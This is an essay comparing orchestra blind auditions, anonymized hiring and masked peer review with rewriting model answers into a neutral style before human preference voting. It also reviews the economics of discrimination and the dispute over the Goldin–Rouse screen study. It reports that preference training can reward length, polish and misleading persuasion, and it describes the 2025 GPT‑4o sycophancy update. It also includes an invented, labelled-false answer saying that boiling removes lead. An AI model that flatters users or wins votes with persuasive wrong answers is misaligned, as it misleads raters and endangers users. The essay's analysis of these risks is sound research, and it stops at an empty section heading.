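# Blind auditions, anonymized applications and masked peer review as precedents for neutralizing the style of model answers

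## What blinding hides and what rewriting a model answer would hide

Blinding means withholding information from an evaluator so that it cannot influence the verdict. Orchestras, employers and scholarly journals have adopted forms of it, mostly to stop evaluators from favouring people for who they are. In a blind audition, a musician plays behind a screen and the jury knows the player only by a number. In anonymized hiring, an employer removes names and other identifying details from applications before anyone draws up a shortlist. In masked peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to reviewers without the authors' names. "Masking" and "anonymizing" mean the same thing as "blinding" in hiring and peer review. Publishers have been moving away from the word "blind". NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard, replaces it with "anonymized" because of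 concerns that "blind" is ableist.

Developers of AI language models often ask people to compare model answers, and they have a related worry that those people may pick an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or confident in tone. One proposed remedy is output neutralization, which means rewriting the answers into one plain style before anyone compares them. In outline, two models, or one model run twice, would answer the same prompt. A language model or a human editor would then rewrite each answer in the common style, keeping its claims. A rater (a person who scores or compares model answers) would see only the prompt and the two rewritten answers, and vote for the better one. The vote would go into a training dataset or a public ranking.

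Neutralizing the style of a model answer resembles putting a musician behind an audition screen. Whether the long experience of orchestras, employers and journals with blinding is evidence about what neutralization would do depends on what each practice hides.

### How a vote reaches a model

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Anyone can make one on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena that ranks models by popular vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, chooses one and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names are shown don't count towards the official rankings. Arena also passes some of the feedback to developers, who use it to build later models.

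The French government runs a similar service. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that it had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The government publishes the votes for research and, where the models' licences allow, for training. The paper credits blind comparison with reducing "brand and expectation biases". A visitor who knows that a famous company built one of the models may expect its answer to be better and therefore judge it to be better.

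Developers can train a model on such pairs directly, or they can first train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual recipe for a reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for paired comparisons that Arena also uses for its rankings. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

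P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance of winning. The developer adjusts the reward model to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected) across the pairs in the dataset, so that its scores predict the votes. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Correctness affects this procedure only through the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being right adds 1 point to an answer's appeal and that polish adds 1.5. A polished wrong answer then leads a plain correct one by half a point and wins about 62% of the time. The reward model learns to score it higher, and the language model learns to produce more like it. The same happens with any feature that wins votes, and researchers have studied length the most. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper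 on the stylistic habits of language models, summarizes earlier findings that raters prefer longer responses, that training on preferences therefore makes responses longer, and that the added length accounts for much of the measured improvement.

It is harder to establish whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers more convincing. The best-known experiment to report this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is in dispute. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method just described.) A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, points to serious faults in the set-up. In one task the reward model scored arguments about a story without having the story, so it could reward little except how plausible they sounded. The critics still accept that optimizing for human feedback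 creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems have already shown the effect when developers trained on user feedback.

OpenAI had a public case of this kind in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more inclined to flatter users and endorse whatever they felt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing answers, but it feeds into training in much the same way.

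### Source, presentation and content

An evaluator might respond to a work's content, source cues or presentation cues. Content is what the work says or does, which is what the evaluator ought to judge. A source cue is information about who or what produced the work, such as a name, sex, employer or model. A presentation cue is a feature of how the work looks or sounds that can change while the content stays the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies five features of model answers that can sway a preference: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A confident tone is another such feature.

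Economists who study hiring name two reasons evaluators can rely on a cue. Taste-based discrimination means favouring a group for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Statistical discrimination means using group membership as a clue to quality, whether or not the belief behind it is accurate. Both have counterparts in rating model answers. A rater may simply like bullet points, or may take length as a sign of thoroughness, which it sometimes is.

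The three human practices hide cues about the source, usually without changing the content. Auditions can do this without affecting the playing at all. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes heavy cloth screens that let sound through and carpets that muffle footsteps, which might reveal a candidate's sex. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and supply the footsteps himself. Only the manager knew which name belonged to each number. The concealment is often temporary. *Inside the Audition Room* (2026) describes the Sydney Symphony Orchestra's current procedure, in which the screen stays up for the first round and comes down later so that candidates can engage with the panel.

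Deleting a name from a job application is even easier. A UK government guide for recruiters, *Sifting job applications and issuing results (vX)*, describes a print option labelled "Hide applicant name". In peer review, the names are mostly on the title page. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, and authors don't learn the reviewers' names in either. Re-identification is still possible, meaning that an evaluator may work out the hidden source from what remains visible, for instance by recognizing a line of research.

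Arena and compar:IA already hide from voters which company's model wrote each answer, much as a screen hides who is playing in an audition, although *Style over Substance* (2026) points out that style can give a model away. Neutralization would hide the presentation, which is made of the same words as the content. A journal can remove a title page without touching the paper's claims, but removing an answer's confident tone requires rewriting the sentences that carry its claims, and each rewritten sentence could change a claim. Fidelity is how completely a rewritten answer keeps the content of the original. It is hardly an issue with a screen, but every rewriting method has to address it.

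Candidates in an orchestral audition receive most of the music in advance, so they all play largely the same notes, and the jury judges their tone and phrasing. Neutralizing an audition would mean having one house musician perform every candidate's part, and the jury would learn almost nothing it wanted to know. Neutralization is conceivable for model answers because their style is supposed to matter less than their claims. But the line between style and content depends on the task. A person who asks for a eulogy or a clear explanation for a child is asking partly for presentation.

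Hiring offers a small human example of rewriting. In *Reduce unconscious bias in CV screening* (2026), the UK government advises employers to anonymize CVs and to let applicants state their experience as a number of years, such as "4 years" instead of "2016 to 2020". The second measure changes the wording of the application. It keeps the amount of experience but removes the dates, which would show any career break. The guidance treats career breaks as something that can unfairly count against an applicant, but an employer who needs recent experience might consider the dates part of the content.

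The same difficulty appears in the sample pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues use to illustrate their five features. Each pair is meant to change only one feature of an answer. But in the pair on length, the longer version of a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol. A rater could reasonably prefer it for those details. In the pair on vagueness, a specific claim about visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes becomes the remark that exercise "supports health". No neutral rewriting could recover the specific claim from the vague one, because much of what makes an answer vague is missing information.

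Developers can also deal with presentation without changing the answers. One way is to tell raters to disregard it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators compared anonymous answers while looking at a reference answer. They were told to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This relies on annotators being able to set aside what they have just read, whereas an audition screen requires no such effort from a jury. Another way is style control, in which developers collect votes on the original answers and then estimate statistically how much of the raters' preference is due to presentation. Arena does this by adding style features to its Bradley–Terry model.

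### One answer before and after

An invented example shows what the rewriting step would have to do. Someone asks whether boiling tap water makes it safe to drink if it contains lead. It does not. Lead is a metal and stays behind as water evaporates, so boiling slightly raises its concentration. Suppose a model answers:

The sample answer below is false. Boiling does not remove lead from water, and it can raise the lead concentration as water evaporates.

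> Great question! Absolutely. Boiling is the **proven, definitive** way to make leaded water safe:
>
> - **Removes lead:** one minute at a rolling boil eliminates it completely.
> - **Works everywhere:** effective for any household tap.
> - **Costs nothing:** no filter required.
>
> Boil it, let it cool, and drink with total confidence. You're clearly taking your family's health seriously!

A neutralized version might read:

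> Boiling tap water for one minute removes all of the lead. This works for water from any household tap, costs nothing and needs no filter. Once the water has cooled, it is safe to drink.

| Removed | Kept |
|---|---|
| The greeting and the compliment | The claim that a one-minute boil removes all the lead |
| Bullet points, bold type and the slogan before each point | The claim that this works for any household tap |
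| "Absolutely", "definitive" and "total confidence" | The claims that it is free and needs no filter |
| "Proven" | The advice to cool the water and drink it |

The plain version is as wrong and as dangerous as the original. Neutralization removes some reasons to vote for it but gives raters no new reason to vote against it, so a rater who does not know how lead behaves still has to find out or guess.

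"Proven" is hard to classify in the table. It should be removed if it is only emphasis, since emphasis is a presentation cue. But read literally, it falsely claims that evidence exists, so deleting it makes the answer look slightly better than it was. "Completely" raised the same question, but the rewrite kept its meaning as "all of the lead" instead of deleting it.

Hedges also cause trouble. Suppose the competing answer is correct but tentative, such as "Boiling probably will not help, and a filter certified for lead would be safer." A rewriter aiming for a uniform tone might drop "probably" and turn a guess into an assertion. If it keeps the word, the two plain answers still differ in confidence. That difference may help the rater if a model's expressed doubt tracks its actual error rate, but may mislead the rater otherwise.

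Finally, the developer must choose which version of the answers to attach the vote to. Suppose the rater picks the tentative answer. If the developer records that as a win over the original bulleted answer, the reward model still trains on text with bullets and bold type, but the votes it has to predict came from raters who never saw them. It will then reward polish only to the extent that polished answers tend to have better content, which is statistical discrimination. If the developer attaches the vote to the plain versions instead, the reward model trains only on plain text. It must later score answers with formatting and flattery that were absent from its training data, unless the developer neutralizes those answers too.

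## When hiding a cue makes a judgment more accurate

Whether hiding a cue makes a judgment more accurate depends on how the evaluator uses it. An employer who dislikes a group will judge applicants more accurately without knowing who belongs to it, but one who has correctly noticed that a group tends to do the job better will lose useful information. Economists developed the theory of both cases for the labour market, and it applies with little change to polish in model answers.

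### Tastes and beliefs

The taste-based account of discrimination goes back to Gary Becker's 1957 model, in which employers dislike hiring Black workers who are just as productive as white ones, some more than others. Kenneth Arrow objected that competition should drive such employers out, because unprejudiced rivals would earn more. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes later models that address this objection by assuming that job search is slow. If some firms refuse to hire Black workers, a Black applicant who turns down an offer can expect a long wait for the next one. Even a firm without prejudice can then offer Black applicants lower wages and still hire them.

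Edmund Phelps described statistical discrimination in 1972. In Phelps's model, the employer cannot see how good an applicant really is and knows only a test score, which is partly luck, and the applicant's group. The best guess combines the two:

estimated quality = λ × (what the evaluator observes) + (1 − λ) × (average for the group)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, identify it with the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the test is perfect, λ is 1 and the group drops out of the formula, while if it is worthless, λ is 0 and the evaluator can use only the group average. So evaluators have the most reason to rely on a group when they can learn the least from the work itself. A rater who cannot follow the argument in a model answer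 is in that position, and the "group" might be answers with tidy headings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.6, that applicants from group A average 60 and that those from group B average 50. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 70. The employer rates the applicant from group A at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 and the applicant from group B at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62.

If the averages are right, this is accurate statistical discrimination. If both groups in fact average 55, the employer has made the same calculation from a false belief. A third employer might know that the groups are equal and mark members of group B down by four points anyway. All three rate the two applicants four points apart, so an outsider who sees only the ratings cannot tell the employers apart.

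Researchers have often overlooked the possibility that discrimination comes from false beliefs. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination. Of these, 49 tried to separate prejudice against a group from beliefs about it, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong. The paper also reports a hiring experiment. Participants playing employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well on the questions. When asked what they expected, the employers said they believed the Americans had done much worse. Under the usual assumption that employers know the facts, their lower offers would have been attributed to prejudice. When they were told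 the true averages, they adjusted their offers in the direction the averages implied.

Aigner and Cain had doubted that such mistakes could last, since an employer who misjudges workers loses money. That argument assumes that evaluators get feedback on their judgments, and Bohren and colleagues point out that some get little or none. Raters of model answers are probably among them, since someone who prefers the wrong answer because it sounds authoritative may never find out that it was wrong.

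### What the evaluator loses and gains

Once the employer no longer knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can use only the overall average. If the groups are the same size, that average is 55, and both applicants who scored 70 get an estimate of 64.

If the groups differ, this makes the ratings less accurate. The employer now underrates the first applicant by two points and overrates the second by two. If quality within each group has a standard deviation of 10 points, the employer's typical error (the root mean square) grows from 6.3 to 6.6 points. If the groups are equal and the employer only believed they differed, the same step reduces the typical error from 6.6 to 6.3 points. Removing a four-point dislike also makes the ratings more accurate, since the dislike carried no information about quality.

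Many beliefs people hold about groups exaggerate a real difference. Suppose the real gap is 10 points and the employer believes it is 15. Knowing the groups still helps, because the exaggeration puts the employer's estimates off by one point in each direction, while hiding the groups would put them off by two. As long as λ stays the same, hiding the group reduces the squared error only when the employer believes in a gap more than twice the real one or has its direction wrong. A bias alone is therefore not enough to justify blinding. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) measures how much each of these motives contributes to reviewers' scores at a conference.

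Tests can also be more reliable for one group than for another, even when the groups are equally able on average. Scores from the group with the noisier test, whether high or low, then change an employer's estimate of ability less. Aigner and Cain noted that these effects cancel out in average pay if each worker earns what the employer expects them to produce. They need not cancel when an employer sets a high standard for hiring, because applicants with noisy scores rarely look good enough to meet it.

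Hiding a cue can do most harm to the people whom the remaining cues measure least accurately. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, studied American laws that stopped employers from checking applicants' credit reports. The bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, even though Black applicants have poorer credit on average. The paper's explanation is that employers' other tools, such as interviews, were about 60% noisier for Black applicants than for white ones, so Black applicants lost more when a relatively precise signal was removed. By the same reasoning, a rewrite that removed all expressions of confidence from model answers would do most harm to a model whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

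### Leaning on the cues that remain

The estimate of 64 assumed that the employer kept the same weight on the test, but a careful employer would raise that weight. Applicants differ more from one another in the combined pool than within either group, so a larger share of the variation in scores reflects real quality. In the example, λ should rise from 0.6 to about 0.65, which raises the estimate for a score of 70 to almost 65. Economists call this kind of shift signal substitution, and it is harmless if the remaining signal is good.

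Employers also look for substitutes when a cue is hidden. In *No More Credit Score*, Shoag (2016) used a large database of job advertisements and found that employers asked for more education and experience after credit-check bans. The bans helped people in the areas with the lowest credit scores but on balance left Black applicants and people under 22 worse off.

Hiding a cue can make judgments less accurate if people replace it with a worse one. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men with distinctively Black or white names to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than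 similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr favor the explanation that employers guessed at criminal records from race and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

It is less certain that this substitution reduced employment. An earlier study by Doleac and Hansen concluded that it did for minority men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, corrects errors in how that study coded the laws. With those corrections, the result holds in one national survey but not in another, much larger one. The reanalysis covers only employment, so it does not change the results of the experiment on callbacks.

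Neutralizing the style of answers can lead raters to make the same kind of guess. If a rewrite removes the bullet points but leaves one answer twice as long as the other, a rater who used to take formatting as a sign of care may start to rely on length.

### A worked example with polish

The following example is illustrative. A rater reads two answers and forms an impression of the quality of each. Each impression is off by a random error, and the size of that error (its standard deviation) is the rater's reading noise. Polish adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer has more of it. The rater picks the answer that made the better impression, so that

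P(choosing the better answer) = Φ((quality gap − polish advantage of the worse answer) ÷ (√2 × reading noise))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The √2 appears because the comparison uses two impressions, each with its own error. When the better answer is the polished one, the polish advantage is negative and adds to the gap.

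Suppose the quality gap is 1, the polish bonus is 0.8 and the reading noise is 1. When polish favours the worse answer, the rater sees an effective gap of 0.2 and is right 56% of the time. When it favours the better answer, the effective gap is 1.8 and the rater is right 90% of the time. Without polish, the rater is right 76% of the time in both cases.

Removing polish thus raises accuracy by 20 percentage points in pairs where the worse answer is more polished and lowers it by 14 points in pairs where the better answer is. Overall accuracy improves only if the worse answer is more polished in more than about 40% of pairs. If polish is unrelated to quality, that share is 50%, and removing polish raises overall accuracy from 73% to 76%. If the better answer is more polished in 75% of pairs, removing polish lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 76%.

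The break-even point depends heavily on how well the rater reads:

| Reading noise | Right when polish favours the worse answer | Right when polish favours the better answer | Right without polish | Removal pays if polish favours the worse answer in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 99% | 92% | 19% of pairs |
| 1 | 56% | 90% | 76% | 40% of pairs |
| 2 | 53% | 74% | 64% | 48% of pairs |

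An expert with a reading noise of 0.5 would usually find the better answer unaided, so polish can do little except mislead them. Polish does help a struggling rater when the better answer is also the more polished one, but these are the raters developers would most like to protect from it.

These figures assume a perfect rewrite. If the rewriting blurs some claims and raises the reading noise from 1 to 1.2, accuracy without polish falls from 76% to 72%, and the break-even share rises from 40% to about 52%. Neutralization would then slightly reduce accuracy even if polish were unrelated to quality. A developer therefore needs to know how often polish accompanies the worse answer on the questions at hand. Measuring this requires a set of answer pairs for which someone has independently established which answer is better.

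### How the people judged respond

People prepare for the evaluation they expect, so hiding a cue can change how hard they try. We have ignored this effect so far by assuming that the work is the same whatever the evaluator can see.

Arrow argued that beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. In a later version by Coate and Loury, which Onuchic describes, workers from two identical groups decide whether to pay for training that employers cannot observe directly. If employers expect few members of one group to have trained, they discount good test results from that group. Members of that group then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right. An accurate belief can therefore cause the difference it describes. Hiding workers' group membership would give everyone the same reason to train, although in principle employers could come to expect that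 few workers of any kind have trained.

*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) applies this sort of reasoning to auditions. An evaluator who is prejudiced against women decides in advance whether to hold a blind audition or ask for CVs, which disclose each candidate's sex and ability. Candidates know how strong the prejudice is. They decide whether to enter and how hard to prepare, and preparing is easier for gifted players. The evaluator then hires the candidate or takes a substitute of unpredictable quality.

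The prejudice ranges from 0 to 2, in units where a well-prepared performance is worth 1 more than a poorly prepared one. With CVs and no prejudice, Droege's formulas imply that hard preparation raises a gifted player's chance of getting the job from 50% to 100%. With a prejudice of 1.5, it raises a gifted woman's chance only from 29% to 57%, and a gifted man's from 71% to 100%. Neither gain is worth the effort, so the woman is discouraged from preparing hard and the man can get by without it.

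In a blind audition, the same evaluator would hire a well-prepared player 79% of the time and a poorly prepared one 21% of the time. Gifted players of both sexes find it worthwhile to prepare hard, while weaker players stay away because preparing takes them too much effort. An evaluator whose prejudice exceeds a certain level therefore does better by choosing not to know a player's sex.

When the evaluator has little prejudice, the result reverses. CVs keep weaker players out, but a blind audition can draw them in, because they can pass for gifted players by preparing hard. The evaluator loses a useful way to screen candidates and gets little in return. Luck also weakens the case for blind auditions. If a poorly prepared player sometimes sounds excellent, a blind audition no longer reliably rewards preparation, and even a very prejudiced evaluator may do better with CVs.

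Blinding can improve incentives even when the evaluator is unprejudiced. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who knows people's ability and ends up too lenient with the able and too strict with the rest. The able can get by on reputation, and the others have little chance of acceptance however hard they work. Blinding holds everyone to a single standard, which often motivates people better but discards what the evaluator knew about them. Blind review is better when most candidates are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the evaluator can judge the quality of the work precisely.

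Hiding the style of model answers would change the answers themselves, through training and through what developers choose to improve. If raters saw only neutralized answers and the developer also scored neutralized text in training, bullet points and compliments would no longer raise a score, and developers would work on whatever still did. That might be accuracy, particularly where raters can check the claims, but it might also be invented detail, which a faithful rewrite would keep.

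## The orchestra screen and the dispute over its effect

The best-known evidence that blinding works comes from American symphony orchestras. Before the 1960s, an orchestra's music director largely decided whom to hire, and most contenders were men who had studied with a small circle of teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s, orchestras began to advertise openings widely, let committees of players judge auditions, and put up screens. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) describes the screen as a way to curb the director's power. *Blind auditions help women succeed* (The Japan Times, 2019) says it was meant to stop conductors from picking their own students and favourites.

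The share of women in orchestras rose over the same period. None of the five most prestigious American orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980, but by the 1990s the New York Philharmonic had 35%. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse tried to measure how much the screen contributed, and critics have disputed their findings since 2019.

### How a screened audition works

An audition at a major American orchestra usually has three live rounds. The preliminary round eliminates unqualified players, and the committee may advance any number of candidates. Players who get through the semifinal are generally good enough to hire. The music director joins the committee for the final, which normally produces one winner. In a screened round, the orchestra disguises the candidates' footsteps, committee members write their ratings next to each candidate's number, and the personnel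 manager withholds the names until the last screened round ends.

Screens are common early in the process and rare at the end. In the auditions that Goldin and Rouse studied, orchestras used one in 84% of preliminaries, 78% of semifinals and 17% of finals. Other stages have no screen. Fang and O'Flaherty point out that many orchestras read CVs and listen to recordings before the live rounds, and that the winner may have to play with the orchestra for a trial period. For one opening at the Metropolitan Opera Orchestra in 2014, 208 people sent in CVs and 67 played in the preliminary round, so about two-thirds of the applicants were out of the running before anyone could have played behind a screen. Fifteen people played in the semifinal and two in the final.

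Goldin and Rouse argue that even trained musicians rarely recognize a candidate by ear, because each candidate typically plays for only 5 to 10 minutes, and the orchestra chooses brief excerpts that leave little room for individuality. A journal reviewer, by contrast, sees a whole paper, with its writing style, methods and citations, and can often guess the author. Musicians and personnel managers told Goldin and Rouse that committee members who try to guess a candidate's identity are usually wrong, but Goldin and Rouse did not check this by comparing guesses with names. One member's correct guess would also have limited influence, since the committee decides together.

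The argument also depends on the excerpts being short. In the Los Angeles Times' *Classical musicians and the terror of the audition* (2014), the violist Carrie Dennis recalls that candidates who reach the second round at the Berlin Philharmonic play a concerto before all the orchestra's musicians. Even with a screen, listeners would have much more time to notice a player's habits during a concerto.

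### Comparing musicians with themselves

Goldin and Rouse obtained eight major orchestras' confidential audition records from the late 1950s to 1995. The records cover 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds, or 14,121 "person-rounds" if each musician's appearance in a round is counted separately. Because the records include names, Goldin and Rouse could follow the same musician across auditions.

In simplified form, their model is

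P(advancing) = α + β × female + γ × blind + δ × (female × blind) + other factors

"Female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "blind" is 1 with a screen and 0 without one. The coefficient β is women's advantage over men when the jury can see them, and γ is how much the screen changes a man's chance. The coefficient that matters is δ, which is how much more the screen changes a woman's chance than a man's. It should be positive if juries that can see the candidates are biased against women.

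In the raw data, the screen's effect on women's chances of advancing, relative to men's, is negative. In preliminaries that led straight to a final, women advanced 1.2 percentage points more often than men when there was no screen, but 4.8 points less often when there was one. Women also did relatively worse behind the screen in every other type of round.

Goldin and Rouse infer that the screen drew weaker women into the auditions, which lowered women's average success. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they could not show it empirically. The raw figures would look much the same if unscreened juries had been favouring women. To get around the problem, Goldin and Rouse looked at musicians who had played the same type of round both with and without a screen:

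| Share advancing, or winning in the finals | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries leading straight to a final | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinals | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Finals | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

In the preliminaries, the screen was associated with a gain of 9.3 points for women and a loss of 2.3 points for men, so women gained 11.6 points relative to men. In the semifinals, it was associated with a loss of 18.3 points for women and a gain of 7.3 points for men.

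A regression with individual fixed effects makes the same kind of comparison while allowing for other factors, such as the year. It gives every musician a separate baseline, which absorbs anything about that person that stays constant, including talent. It then estimates how much better or worse musicians did than their baselines when there was a screen. Only musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen provide evidence for this estimate. They account for just 639 of the 5,395 person-rounds in the regression for preliminaries without a semifinal.

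Fixed effects don't control for things that change over time, so δ would be too high if women improved faster than men between their earlier, unscreened auditions and their later, screened ones. Goldin and Rouse therefore added controls for how many auditions a musician had attended and how long ago the last one was, and the results hardly changed.

These are the estimates of δ with those controls, in percentage points:

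| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries leading straight to a final | +11.1 | 6.7 | −2 to +24 |
| Semifinals | −23.5 | 13.3 | −50 to +3 |
| Finals | +33.1 | 18.1 | −2 to +69 |
| Three orchestras that changed policy, all rounds together | +4.1 | 3.9 | −4 to +12 |

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if someone repeated the study with new samples of the same size. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate and contains the effects that fit the data reasonably well. All four intervals include zero.

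The bottom row adds orchestra fixed effects, in case orchestras with screens were already fairer to women. It compares a musician's auditions for the same orchestra before and after that orchestra changed its policy. Adding these effects barely altered the estimate, which was 4.4 points without them, so differences between orchestras probably don't explain it. But 4.4 points was already too small to distinguish from zero. The three orchestras also changed their policies for different rounds (one for preliminaries, one for semifinals and one for finals), so the estimate mixes rounds in which the screen seemed to help women with rounds in which it seemed to hurt them.

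### Eight wins in the finals

The largest estimate comes from the finals, but it rests on only 67 person-rounds, played by the few musicians who had competed in finals both with and without a screen. Women won 4 of their 17 appearances behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one, while men won none of 12 behind a screen and 2 of 15 without one. There were only eight wins in total. If one of the four women who won behind the screen had lost to one of the men, women's gain relative to men in these raw figures would have fallen from 28 percentage points to 14.

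Goldin and Rouse found a negative δ for the semifinals across periods, instruments and orchestras. They suggest that committees may have practised a form of affirmative action, advancing more women when they could see who was a woman. That may be true, but if a positive δ means that the screen removed a bias against women and a negative δ means that it removed one in their favour, almost any pattern of results would count as evidence that screens make juries impartial.

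Goldin and Rouse also estimated the screen's effect on who was hired, rather than who advanced a round, by comparing completely screened auditions with all others. The estimated effect was an increase of about 1 percentage point in a woman's chance of being hired, relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3. Fewer than 3% of candidates win, so one point would be a large effect if it were real, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that it is.

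They also looked at rosters, the lists of players in concert programmes, which showed 1,128 new members of 11 orchestras between 1970 and 1996. Adopting a screen was associated with a 7.5-point rise in the chance that a new member was a woman. Women's share of new hires rose 25 points, from about 10% before 1970 to 35% in the 1990s. The often-repeated finding that screens explain about 30% of the increase comes from dividing 7.5 by 25. The 7.5-point estimate was not statistically significant either, so the true share could be much larger or zero.

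### The critics and Goldin's reply

The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen examined these tables in a 2019 blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, and found no statistically significant evidence in the study that blind auditions help women. Pallesen stressed that the raw data point the other way and that the samples of people who auditioned both with and without a screen are too small to support a conclusion.

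Pallesen also objected to the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The main table of fixed-effects results has one p-value below that threshold, 0.042 for the finals. With eight tests, one low value could easily occur by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, raises the 0.042 to about 0.33.

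That p-value tests whether women did better in screened finals than in unscreened ones, but the dispute is over δ, which measures whether women gained more than men did. δ does not give the study strong support either, because none of the estimates of it in that table is significant at the 5% level. Goldin and Rouse describe the effects in preliminaries and finals as statistically significant, which is true only at the 10% level.

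The statistician Andrew Gelman took up the criticism in a May 2019 blog post, quoted in Hot Air (2019). Goldin and Rouse had defended their estimates by saying that almost all were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Gelman replied that small, noisy samples produce large estimates by chance, so a large estimate is not reassuring when its standard error is also large. He also objected that the paper's conclusion gives a figure of 50 percent without a standard error.

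Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the dispute to a wider audience that October in the *Wall Street Journal*. In a passage that The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias in orchestra hiring* reproduces, Sommers suggests that the screens may have reflected changing attitudes, and that those attitudes, rather than the screens, helped women. Women advanced in law and medicine without screens, and the Cleveland Orchestra did not use them.

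This objection is strongest against the roster results. Most finals had no screen, so a director who had become friendlier to women could have hired more of them at about the time the orchestra adopted screens for its early rounds. Goldin and Rouse allowed each orchestra its own trend over time, which controls for gradual change but not for a sudden shift. The objection is weaker against the results for a single screened round, because a jury that cannot tell who is a woman cannot act on its attitude to women. Cleveland shows that an orchestra could hire more women without a screen. But Goldin and Rouse never claimed that the screen caused the whole increase in female hires, and they attribute another third of it to the larger number of women auditioning.

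In an interview with the Bloomberg columnist Faye Flam, published in The Japan Times, Goldin replied that the disputed number comes only from people who auditioned both with and without a screen, and applies only to certain stages. That clarifies what the number refers to but doesn't answer the complaint about its standard error. Flam correctly adds that noisy data do not prove that the screen had no effect or that there was no discrimination. The interval for preliminaries runs from a slight disadvantage for women to a gain of 24 percentage points, which would more than double the 19.3% who advanced without a screen. The preliminary results suggest a benefit but are too weak to establish one, and the evidence from the finals is weaker still.

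### How "50 percent" spread

Goldin and Rouse write in their conclusion that the screen increases "by 50 percent" the probability that a woman will advance from certain preliminary rounds. The figure probably comes from the musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen. Among them, women advanced 28.6% of the time with the screen and 19.3% without it, a relative increase of 48%. The standard errors for those two percentages imply that the 9.3-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +21 points.

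Goldin and Rouse had used the number in a 1997 working paper before the journal article appeared. The working paper's abstract lacked the later warning about large standard errors. A summary of their work in the *NBER Digest* that year still limited the number to "certain preliminary audition rounds". Reason's *Orchestral Maneuvers* changed this to "early rounds".

Rice (2013), in *Gender Equality*, wrote that a screen in the preliminary round was enough to raise a woman's chance of reaching the finals by 50%, and the *Guardian* printed the same claim. The claim fits only auditions without a semifinal. For preliminaries followed by a semifinal, Goldin and Rouse estimated an effect of −2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 25 points because only three such rounds took place without a screen.

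Later accounts changed the claim from women advancing in auditions to women being hired. A note on the American Economic Association's page for *Is Blind Hiring the Best Hiring?* (2016) reported that the practice made women more likely to be "hired or promoted". Even a Hot Air article meant to debunk the study describes it as finding that orchestras were 50 percent more likely to hire women. By then other works had cited the paper about 1,500 times.

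### Asian musicians in the same orchestras

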